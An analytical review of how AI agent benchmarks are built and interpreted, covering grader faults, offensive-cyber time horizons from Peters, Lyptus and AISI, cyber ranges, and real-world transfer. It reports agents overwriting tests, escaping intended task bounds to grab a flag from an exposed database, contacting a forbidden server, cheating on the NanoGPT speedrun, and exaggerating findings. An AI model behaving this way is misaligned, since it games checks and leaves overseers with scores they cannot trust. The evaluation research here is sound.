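*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch faults in benchmarks. The checklist requires that only an agent with the ability being tested can do the task (task validity), and that the grader passes an attempt only if the agent completed the task (outcome validity). A third part covers how openly the designers report a benchmark's weaknesses.

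Applying the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks revealed problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the right response to an impossible request was to leave the records unchanged. On a programming benchmark, an agent could get a perfect score by overwriting the tests meant to check its work.

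Cybench passed every check on tasks and outcomes. A flag is hard to guess, the agent can't reach the container that holds the answers, and each challenge starts from a clean state. But it got no points for measures against contamination or plans to update the challenges. Two of Cybench's authors also worked on the checklist, so the audit wasn't fully independent.

CVE-Bench, whose lead author was also Zhu, did worse. It has no flag, so its grader detects successful attacks by their effects. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database's log without checking that the command had run. An agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in a request, which inflated scores by 32.5%. For another type, the agent was supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed so consistently that Zhu and colleagues became suspicious and found that an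 agent could contact the server directly. Blocking that shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

Zhu and colleagues say that the checklist reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points overall. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper that traces the benchmark's versions, reports that no agent in the original CVE-Bench paper had a success rate above 12.5%, so the 33-point reduction can't be a correction to those results. It presumably refers to other runs or to a subset of the tasks.

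The repairs went into version 2.0, but *CyberEvolver* notes that OpenAI used version 1.0 in February 2026 when it reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on 34 of the 40 tasks. OpenAI may have fixed the faults itself, but unless readers know whether it did, they can't tell how many of those passes were real attacks, so the increase from 12.5% isn't a reliable measure of progress.

A grader's errors matter more when an agent gets repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, an agent that can't do the task has an 18% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts.

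A flag removes most of this problem, but an agent can still get the flag without solving the challenge. In the tests by Wiz Research and Irregular, one agent ran out of ways to attack the website and began to explore the environment it was running in. A configuration mistake had left open a database containing information about the test, including the flag, which the agent submitted. Grading could not detect this because the flag was correct. Evaluators can only catch such cases by reading what the agent did, as METR does for suspicious runs. It also helps to have a person solve the challenge first, to run an agent that does nothing, and to investigate any result that is surprisingly good or bad.

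### A scaffold that hides ability

The faults described so far mostly inflate agents' scores. A weak scaffold lowers them, because an agent may fail for lack of a suitable tool or because the software keeps too little of its earlier work. But the same tool can help one model and hinder another. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a fuller command-line terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%.

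CTFs may not reveal how much the scaffold matters on a larger job. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2026), Lin, Jones and colleagues had agents and ten paid professionals look for weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Their scaffold, ARTEMIS, can start helper agents, keep notes and continue for many hours. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with the benchmark's own scaffold, a difference of about one challenge. On the live network, Lin and colleagues gave points for each finding's severity and technical difficulty. There, GPT-5 scored 53 with ARTEMIS and 19 with the Cybench scaffold, which stopped after less than two hours.

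A refusal can also be mistaken for inability. Claude Code found nothing on the university network because it declined the task, whereas ARTEMIS, using some of the same models, attempted it. Evaluators who want to know what a determined attacker could do should therefore try several scaffolds and check failed runs for refusals. Comparisons between developers are especially doubtful. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with its own scaffold and took competitors' scores from their publications, without independent verification.

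### When nobody names the target

A CTF player knows that a particular system has a flaw and that finding it will produce a flag, whereas an attacker or security tester often has to start by deciding where to look.

Wiz Research and Irregular tested how much it helps an agent to be given a specific target. They based ten challenges on real security incidents and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the second half of 2025. When the agents had a specific website to attack, they solved nine of the ten challenges, six of them for less than $1 per success. The researchers then gave the agents only the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find weaknesses anywhere in it. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site and often abandoned promising leads, whereas a human tester had concentrated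 on them.

A success still cost less than $10. The wide-scope test was also fairly easy, since the domain held ten sites with planted flaws, each marked by a flag. The ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study found 49 different vulnerabilities among about 8,000 machines. When flaws are spread that thinly, having to search for them could well multiply the cost by much more than 2.5.

The researchers also describe a real investigation into how an intruder had got into a customer's system. An agent spent an hour and about 500 actions examining three locations from an initial search and found nothing. A person searched more widely and found the opening in about five minutes. This was a single case, and the person had the advantage of having watched the agent fail, but it suggests that an agent can rely too heavily on its starting information. A CTF would rarely reveal this, because the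 starting information it provides is nearly always relevant.

CTFs also leave out the work that false alarms create. A wrong flag just scores zero, whereas somebody has to check every weakness that an agent reports in a real network. In one version of ARTEMIS, 55% of the submitted findings were valid, and in the other, 82% were. Eight of the ten professionals made no invalid reports. Wiz Research and Irregular also saw agents exaggerate minor findings when they had no flag to find.

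### RAND's retest

The research institute RAND had earlier tested whether AI helps people hack. Its participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in security. They had up to eight hours and access to the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Their instructions were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person stepped in only when a process stopped responding. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

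The retest is good evidence that a person without expertise can now solve a CTF of this difficulty by installing a program and asking it to do the work. It doesn't show how much of the change came from better models, because RAND also switched from a chatbot that advises a person to an agent that acts on its own. Tang and colleagues' competition suggests that the switch to agents matters a lot. People there often limited their AI assistants by giving them poor instructions and too little context, while the best agents, working alone, beat most of the teams. An experiment that used the same model in the 2025 chatbots and the 2026 agents could separate the two effects.

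The times are also hard to compare with METR's. "Under an hour" is how long the agents ran, and eight hours was the participants' time limit. Hardly anyone finished the harder challenges, so RAND has no measured human time for them and can't calculate a time horizon from the retest.

In one case, a model used the progress another model had made on the same system. Sperisen and colleagues see a security risk in this, because agents might exploit systems that someone else has broken into and nobody has fully repaired. The leftover progress was also a flaw in the test, because the checklist requires evaluators to restore the environment before each run. This run was presumably quicker and cheaper than it would have been from a clean start.

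Sperisen and colleagues go further than their data when they say it is reasonable to assume that novices can, or very soon will, exploit many unpatched systems. That may well be true, but their agents knew which system to attack and nobody was trying to stop them. A novice would first have to find a vulnerable target and then avoid being noticed. Sperisen and colleagues accept that the lack of defenders is a limitation. They think CTFs may be close to saturation and want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks, although such tests cost much more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

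## How long are the cyber tasks that agents can complete?

Evaluators can also fit METR's success curve to hacking challenges if they know how long each one takes a person. Competitions supply automatically marked challenges, but they rarely record how long a typical expert needs.

Three groups have published cyber horizons. Sean Peters, in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (July 2025), applied METR's method as a self-funded hobby project. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons* in 2026, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, summarises. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its own estimates in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

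| | Peters | Lyptus Research | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552, from five benchmarks | 291, from seven benchmarks | AISI's own suite, with tasks of up to 12 hours |
| Human times | First solve times for 40 tasks, mostly AI-assisted estimates for the rest | Estimates calibrated by ten security professionals | Timed experts for over a third, expert estimates for the rest |
| Limit per attempt | 15 or 25 actions on CTFs | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
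| Success threshold | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Doubling time | About 5 months since 2019 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 months since 2024 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Example of a horizon | 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025 | 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The horizons range from six minutes to more than three hours, and AI progress explains only part of the difference.

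### The fastest team's time

Cybench was the only one of Peters's benchmarks with recorded human times. These are the first solve times that Zhang and colleagues used to grade difficulty, so each is the fastest team's time in its competition. That time tends to be shorter when more teams enter, even if the typical team is no faster.

Suppose the median time for a challenge is three hours, and about two thirds of teams need between an hour and a half and six hours. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest of 50 teams will typically need about 38 minutes, and the fastest of 500 about 22. Team members can also divide the work, and the best players in the world enter these contests. If the fastest of 50 teams sets the time for each challenge, an agent that solves half of all such challenges would get a horizon of 38 minutes, even though a typical expert needs three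 hours.

A commenter on Peters's post raised this objection. Peters agreed, and said he had also used first solve times as the main reference for his other CTF estimates. The bias could therefore have shortened his time estimates for nearly all of the longer tasks. He thought it might explain much of the gap between his six-minute horizon and METR's horizon of about an hour for software tasks.

First solve times can also be too long. The clock keeps running while teams sleep or work on other challenges, so a puzzle that everyone leaves until the second day appears to take a day to solve. An unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, suggests that both errors occur. Peters's times for Cybench challenges ranged from two minutes to 25 hours, while those in the Lyptus study ranged from 37 minutes to 6.3 hours. Lyptus used fewer of the challenges, which may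 explain some of the difference.

If the professionals' times are right, first solve times also exaggerate how fast agents' time horizons grow. An agent that progressed from the easiest Cybench challenge to the hardest would lengthen its horizon about 750-fold as measured by first solve times, but only tenfold by the professionals' times.

### From six minutes to three hours

For the shortest tasks, Peters wrote 200 very short questions and added 162 exercises in turning a written request into a computer command. He timed himself on a sample of the questions and estimated the rest of the times for both sets, partly with AI help. Each model attempted each task only once, and Peters thought o4-mini's slight lead over the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was most likely noise. He also found that some existing benchmark tasks were impossible to solve, and that models searched the web for published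 solutions until he restricted their access.

In *Extending cyber task horizons*, published that November, Peters listed the study's weaknesses and announced that he and Jack Payne would run a larger version. All of his longer tasks had come from CTFs, so they planned to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use flaws in real software. They also planned to run each model three to five times and pay a professional to estimate task lengths. The Lyptus study uses Peters's original five benchmarks plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym.

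Peters estimates that horizons have doubled about every five months since 2019, while the Lyptus study's doubling time for that period is 9.8 months. The Lyptus study's 5.7-month figure is closer to his but covers a different period. Much of the disagreement must come from the oldest models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't use tools, so Peters gave them a zero on every CTF. If horizons had doubled every five months from GPT-2's release in November 2019 to reach six minutes in mid-2025, GPT-2's horizon would have been about three hundredths of a second, which is shorter than any of his tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* says the Lyptus study put GPT-2 at 30 seconds.

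The two studies' estimates also differ by more than AI progress between the two dates can explain. Going from six minutes in mid-2025 to three hours in February 2026 would take about five doublings in eight to ten months, or one every two months or less. Neither study found growth that fast. Extending the Lyptus trend back from February 2026 gives a horizon of roughly an hour for mid-2025, about ten times Peters's estimate.

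AISI's data fits the higher level better. Its 16-minute figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, is an 80% horizon. METR's 50% horizons were typically four to six times as long as its 80% horizons. At that ratio, Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon would be 64 to 96 minutes. This conversion is rough because the ratio may differ for hacking tasks, but the result is much closer to an hour than to six minutes.

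### What five times as many tokens can do

GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon in the Lyptus study rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had 10 million tokens per attempt instead of 2 million, according to The Decoder. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, AI progress would take about ten months to produce the same increase.

A token budget usually covers what the model reads as well as what it writes. At each step, the scaffold normally sends the model the whole record of its work so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to that record, the model reads 100,000 tokens at step 50 and has read about 2.5 million in total by then. By step 100, the total is about 10 million, so doubling the number of steps takes about four times the budget. Some scaffolds slow this growth by replacing earlier steps with a summary.

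In this example, an agent with 2 million tokens has to stop after about 45 steps, which is enough for a challenge that needs ten steps but not for one that needs 60, however capable the model is. Longer tasks tend to need more steps, so a tight budget mostly makes agents fail long tasks they could otherwise complete, which shortens the horizon.

However, the larger budget may not account for the whole increase to 10.5 hours. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* says that Lyptus reran only the failed attempts. Those tasks got a second try as well as more tokens, while lucky passes from the first round still counted. Rerunning the failures with 2 million tokens would have shown how much of the improvement came from the second try.

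The new figure is also an extrapolation, since the longest task in the summary's list takes a person 6.8 hours.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) also studied the effect of larger token budgets, using seven benchmarks that included 71 CTF challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Larger budgets substantially improved performance in cybersecurity and several other fields, and newer models usually reached higher scores at the largest budgets. A low fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, and make progress look slower than it is. The Lyptus researchers also thought they were underestimating the rate of progress.

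A published cyber horizon describes a model with a particular scaffold and budget. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the 3.1-hour horizon better indicates what someone could do cheaply, and the 10.5-hour horizon, if it holds up, indicates what someone could do with more money. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets and comparing successive models at the same budget. Otherwise, a developer that raised the budget between releases would appear to have improved its model.

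The token budget also affects comparisons between hacking and software work. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks and 3.2 hours in the Lyptus study. But METR checks that its token limit is high enough not to hold an agent back, whereas Lyptus kept the limit at 2 million tokens. At that limit, GPT-5.3 Codex had almost the same cyber horizon as Opus 4.6. With a larger budget, its horizon was 10.5 hours, close to METR's figure for Opus 4.6.

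Peters suggested that hacking might be harder for agents because a single wrong step can ruin an attack and the agent gets little feedback about what went wrong. That may be true, but human times and token limits could account for most of the gap he was trying to explain.

### Two models above AISI's trend

In November 2025, AISI first estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5 months. AISI warns that it had few models to work with, and even fewer for the earlier estimate, so progress may have sped up less than the two figures suggest.

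AISI also calculated that METR's 80% horizons for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The similar rate is some evidence that AISI's choice of tasks isn't producing the trend. A fully independent measurement would be stronger evidence, because both organisations test many of the same models, and cyber and software tasks require overlapping skills.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trends. If Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes was typical for its date, a doubling every 4.7 months would have given an 80% horizon of about 45 minutes by April 2026. But AISI's suite has six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

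These results show a large improvement, but not how large, because both models were at the limit of what the suite can measure, as Mythos Preview was on METR's. AISI keeps the budget at 2.5 million tokens and the scaffold simple, partly to keep results comparable over time and partly so that agents fail often enough for it to calculate a horizon. Without the token limit, success rates were too high to fit a horizon. AISI also had only a few timed human attempts at the six longest tasks, so the scale is least certain at the lengths that matter most for the newest models.

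AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index instead of using task lengths. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. So the jump doesn't depend on AISI's suite, but on this index Mythos Preview accounts for most of it.

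### The Last Ones

Most CTF challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack on a company may involve dozens of connected steps. No model had solved any of AISI's expert-level CTFs before April 2025. Mythos Preview could solve 73% of them by April 2026, but AISI considered even these challenges too isolated to represent a real attack. To test whether agents can carry out such an attack, AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones". It simulates a corporate network, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

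An agent must be very reliable at each step to complete a long chain. If it has an independent 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps, it completes the whole chain about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it does so 19% of the time, and at 98.4%, 60% of the time. A fairly small gain in per-step reliability can therefore take an agent from almost never finishing to usually finishing. AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which is helpful because it improves more gradually.

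In results AISI published in May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The new Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. It was stronger than the version AISI had tested earlier under the same name, and AISI notes that its estimates can therefore change without a new model release.

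Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models on this range. If both had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

The six completions also don't show that Mythos Preview has a 20-hour horizon. The Last Ones is a single task, and AISI leaves its ranges out of its horizon calculations because it has only two. The agents could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in AISI's horizon tests.

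An agent can also have a long horizon on separate challenges but do badly on connected ones. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model with the 3.1-hour and 10.5-hour horizons. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model did well on individual tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Its performance fell when tasks required prolonged coordination or decisions under time pressure.

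AISI found a similar difference in July 2026, when it tested an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's individual tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. It was therefore four to seven months behind the leading models, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models released between January and September 2025 that AISI had measured. Lyptus had found a gap of 5.7 months for another open-weight model, GLM-5. However, a horizon based on individual tasks can understate the delay on connected attacks.

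Even the ranges are easier than most real targets. AISI describes them as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has a foothold, so an agent doesn't have to break in. No one watches for suspicious activity, removes the intruder or repairs a flaw during the attack, so the agent can try one approach after another, and a failed attempt only uses up tokens.

An agent that completes The Last Ones in six of ten attempts might succeed much less often if a security team could shut it out after the first alarm. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, cites a March 2026 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, which should show how much they reduce agents' success rates.

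## Do benchmark time horizons carry over to real work?

An Epoch AI essay from 2025 used email to explain why a long time horizon doesn't mean that AI can take over every shorter job. That spring, the best agents had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. Most emails take less time than that to write, yet people still wrote their own. A model could have written fluent replies to the messages the essay's author had received, but it didn't know whether he was interested in a job, when he was free, or what he and a colleague had already said about a project.

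METR's tasks mostly avoid this difficulty by being self-contained, so agents may do much better on them than on real work. If real work shortened every model's horizon by the same factor, METR's chart would overstate the horizons but still show the correct growth rate. If that factor increased over time, the chart would overstate the growth rate too.

### What the tasks leave out

Witkin bases his complaint about realism on five differences between METR's tasks and real work, all listed in METR's original paper. The tasks are scored automatically, none involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or punish a single mistake. The surroundings usually stay the same unless the agent changes them. In a real office, the programmer updating the sales report might find that a colleague had changed the data format while she was working, and a wrong figure might reach the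 directors before she could correct it. Lee adds that people at work may disagree afterwards about whether a job was done well.

Thomas Kwa concedes most of this in METR's January 2026 note and explains that better task design can't easily fix it. Developers already train their models extensively on tasks that a program can score. To avoid overestimating real-world performance altogether, METR would have to write more realistic tasks of this kind than the developers do, which Kwa considers hard.

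### Messy tasks

The original paper tried to measure how much realism matters. It listed 16 "messiness" factors, such as an environment that changes on its own or scoring that isn't purely automatic, and scored each task by how many applied. Witkin points out that no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result.

The 30% figure is hard to interpret alone because it also depends on how long the messier tasks were, and it is old because the models came from early 2025 or before. But METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks even at the same length, which supports Witkin's point about the level of the horizons. Agents had also improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, so messiness didn't seem to slow the trend. These results cover only the messiness within METR's suite, where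 even the messier half involved no other agents.

### Code that passes but isn't usable

Automatic scoring can also pass work that isn't ready to use. In August 2025, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects and judged the results by automatic tests and by manual review. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR considered none of it ready to merge into the projects' shared code. The code often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own.

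METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a similar study using SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs. In results reported in March 2026, METR found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent would never have better than even odds of producing usable work, however short the task. This would overstate the agents' shortcomings, because they had no chance to respond to criticism, whereas a human contributor normally revises the code after a review. An agent whose work was rejected might still have done most of the job, since adding missing documentation, for example, may take only a few minutes. A horizon based on merging would not count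 that work.

### Is 50% too low?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responds to the excitement over Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours. He argues that generative AI's main problem is reliability, which the time-horizon graph doesn't address because it requires only 50% success. The graph also covers only software, and a software engineer's job may involve overseeing projects that last months. Marcus doubts that the model could watch a new two-hour film and sensibly discuss its plot.

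Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had made a related complaint a year earlier in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praised the care that went into METR's tasks and most of its technical report, but said that METR had left the report's qualifications out of its blog and tweets.

How much the 50% threshold matters depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a job takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking the result takes c hours. If the person redoes every failed job from scratch, the expected human time is:

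c + (1 − p)T

Delegating saves time only when the checking time, c, is less than p × T, the agent's chance of success multiplied by the time the job would take a person. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on the four-hour sales-report job and checking takes half an hour, the expected human time is two and a half hours, a saving of an hour and a half. If checking takes more than two hours, the programmer would save time by writing the update herself. At an 80% success rate, that limit rises to 3.2 hours.

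Marcus's objection is therefore decisive for work that goes straight to a customer or has errors that are hard to spot, but weaker for work that someone can check quickly. However, the formula assumes that the check catches every error. A reviewer who misses some would need a more reliable agent.

### A two-minute horizon for making coffee

A time horizon also depends on the kind of work. According to Kwa's note for METR, a follow-up study found similar horizons for mathematics and software. Horizons for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

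A 40- to 100-fold gap puts horizons for visual computer work five to seven doublings behind those for software. If both grow at the same rate, that is a lag of about three to four years when horizons double every seven months, or a year and a half to two years when they double every 3.6 months. The rates may differ, however, because developers may suddenly make progress on a weakness such as perception, or may put little effort into it.

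Another example from Epoch AI is OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. In 2025, the best agents completed a little over 40%, although their time horizons on software tasks were already around an hour. The author expected agents to nearly saturate OSWorld by the end of that year.

Horizons can also look absurdly long in some domains. The Epoch AI essay cites Tamay Besiroglu's estimate that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. His conversion from chess ratings to human time is speculative, but the example shows why success in one narrow field is a poor guide to others. By some measures, people can do only about 35% of tasks in the US economy remotely, and software is a small part of that.

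Even within software, the time a task takes a human may not predict whether a model will succeed at it. On SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although expensive jobs should generally take more hours. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

One possible explanation is that price is a poor measure of time, because clients also pay for urgency or misjudge how hard a job is. Another is that the jobs vary too little in length to reveal a relation with success, which is easy to see in METR's tasks because their lengths vary so widely. Among tasks of similar length, other kinds of difficulty matter more, as GPT-5's uneven record on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours showed. Length may therefore be of little help to an employer deciding whether to give an agent a two-hour job or a four-hour one.

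### OpenAI's own research tasks

Data from inside AI companies can test whether benchmark time horizons carry over to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports how often agents working on their own completed tasks for the company's researchers. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

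OpenAI describes both the success rates and the task lengths as estimates. A task counts as a success only if nobody intervened, so it could count as a failure because the researcher changed her mind halfway through, even if the agent was doing well. Success is also harder to judge than on METR's suite, because a real assignment has no hidden flag or correct file for a program to compare with the result.

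The rates also vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
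| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Monitoring a training run for a day might take a person many hours, mostly spent waiting, while a small change to the inference code might take two. Task length alone would therefore predict a higher rate for inference code than for monitoring, but the rate is lower. The low rate for inference code also counts against the expectation that agents are best at programming, the kind of work that makes up most of METR's suite.

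OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what its researchers delegate. If they learned which jobs suit an agent, success rates would rise even if the agents had not improved. But if they gave harder jobs to better agents, success rates would understate the gain in ability. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping its tasks fixed.

### Is the gap widening?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do by a large and growing margin. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The horizons predicted from benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as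 OpenAI's.

The predictions Naam used for comparison, about six and nine hours, were converted from newer models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR. Using Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of about four hours instead would reduce the gaps to about 27-fold and 15-fold, though Mythos Preview is an older model from another company.

Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in how well people know the code they work on. METR bases its task lengths on capable newcomers, who took roughly five to 18 times as long as maintainers in its own test. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know their code well, a task that takes them 16 minutes could take a newcomer one and a half to five hours. Naam acknowledges this difference, which he puts at up to tenfold, but says it is too small to explain the gaps he found. It could still explain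 most or all of the gap between OpenAI's figure and the four-hour measurement.

Showing that the gap is widening requires data from more than one date. Google published figures for only one period, so this part of the argument relies on OpenAI's data. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough version of METR's calculation if the two groups of tasks are treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

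| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

By this calculation, the 80% horizon hardly grew, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. METR's horizons would have grown about 3.8-fold over the same period if they doubled every 3.6 months. The gap therefore widened about threefold at 80% success but only about 1.5-fold at 50%.

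The 80% figure is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because it relies on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time about eight months instead of 19. The 50% horizon would barely have changed. Naam used OpenAI's fuller monthly figures, so his estimate should be more stable than this one, but changes in what researchers delegate affect both.

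OpenAI's data is good evidence that agents are less reliable on its researchers' assignments than benchmark horizons suggest. It also gives some support to Naam's claim that the gap is growing. But it doesn't show that progress on real work is slow, since a doubling every five months is faster than METR's original seven-month trend.

### Tasks that require judgment

The judgment tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues cover some of the work that automatic scoring leaves out. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

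It is unclear how badly the models did at designing evaluations. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But it also quotes METR as rating newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if a model can clear the bar without producing useful designs.

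The models seem to have improved, but a rating against a standard can't be converted into a doubling time. A program can't mark such tasks, so each result depends on the opinions of a few experts. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the summary, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models did badly on them.

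METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar contrast inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, as in optimising a program or finding vulnerabilities, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary.

### Cost instead of hours

METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", measured in dollars, which The Decoder describes as the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more with a smaller budget, and the human does with a larger one. The budget includes human labour, running the agent and computing power for experiments.

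Suppose human researchers improve a program by 1% for every $2,500 they spend, while an agent improves it by 1% with its first $500 and then finds nothing more. With a budget of $1,000, the agent achieves 1% and the humans 0.4%. With $2,500, both achieve 1%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500. With a larger budget, the humans do better.

METR measured agents' expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, where it valued the human work at $150 an hour, or about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents started from a highly optimised record from March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, whereas METR valued the total human effort at about $250,000. Claude Opus 4.8 found a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 one of about 1%, but the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

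The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but considered most of them minor adjustments. Agents also tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

This measure gives credit for partial progress and shows where an agent stops being worth the money. Like a horizon in hours, though, it depends on an uncertain estimate of human effort. If a 1% gain actually costs people $5,000, the horizon in the example doubles to $5,000 even if the agent stays the same. METR also tested agents working alone on a single, easily measured problem, and did not include newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

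### How much time agents save people

At work, people usually give an agent instructions, check what it did and correct it. Kwa says in METR's January note that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up requires data on all the time people spend doing this.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot of a more direct method. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI. A program's running time is also easy to measure, and agents tend to do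 well on this kind of task for that reason.

Researchers evidently find agents useful even when they often fail. OpenAI surveyed its researchers on what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express.

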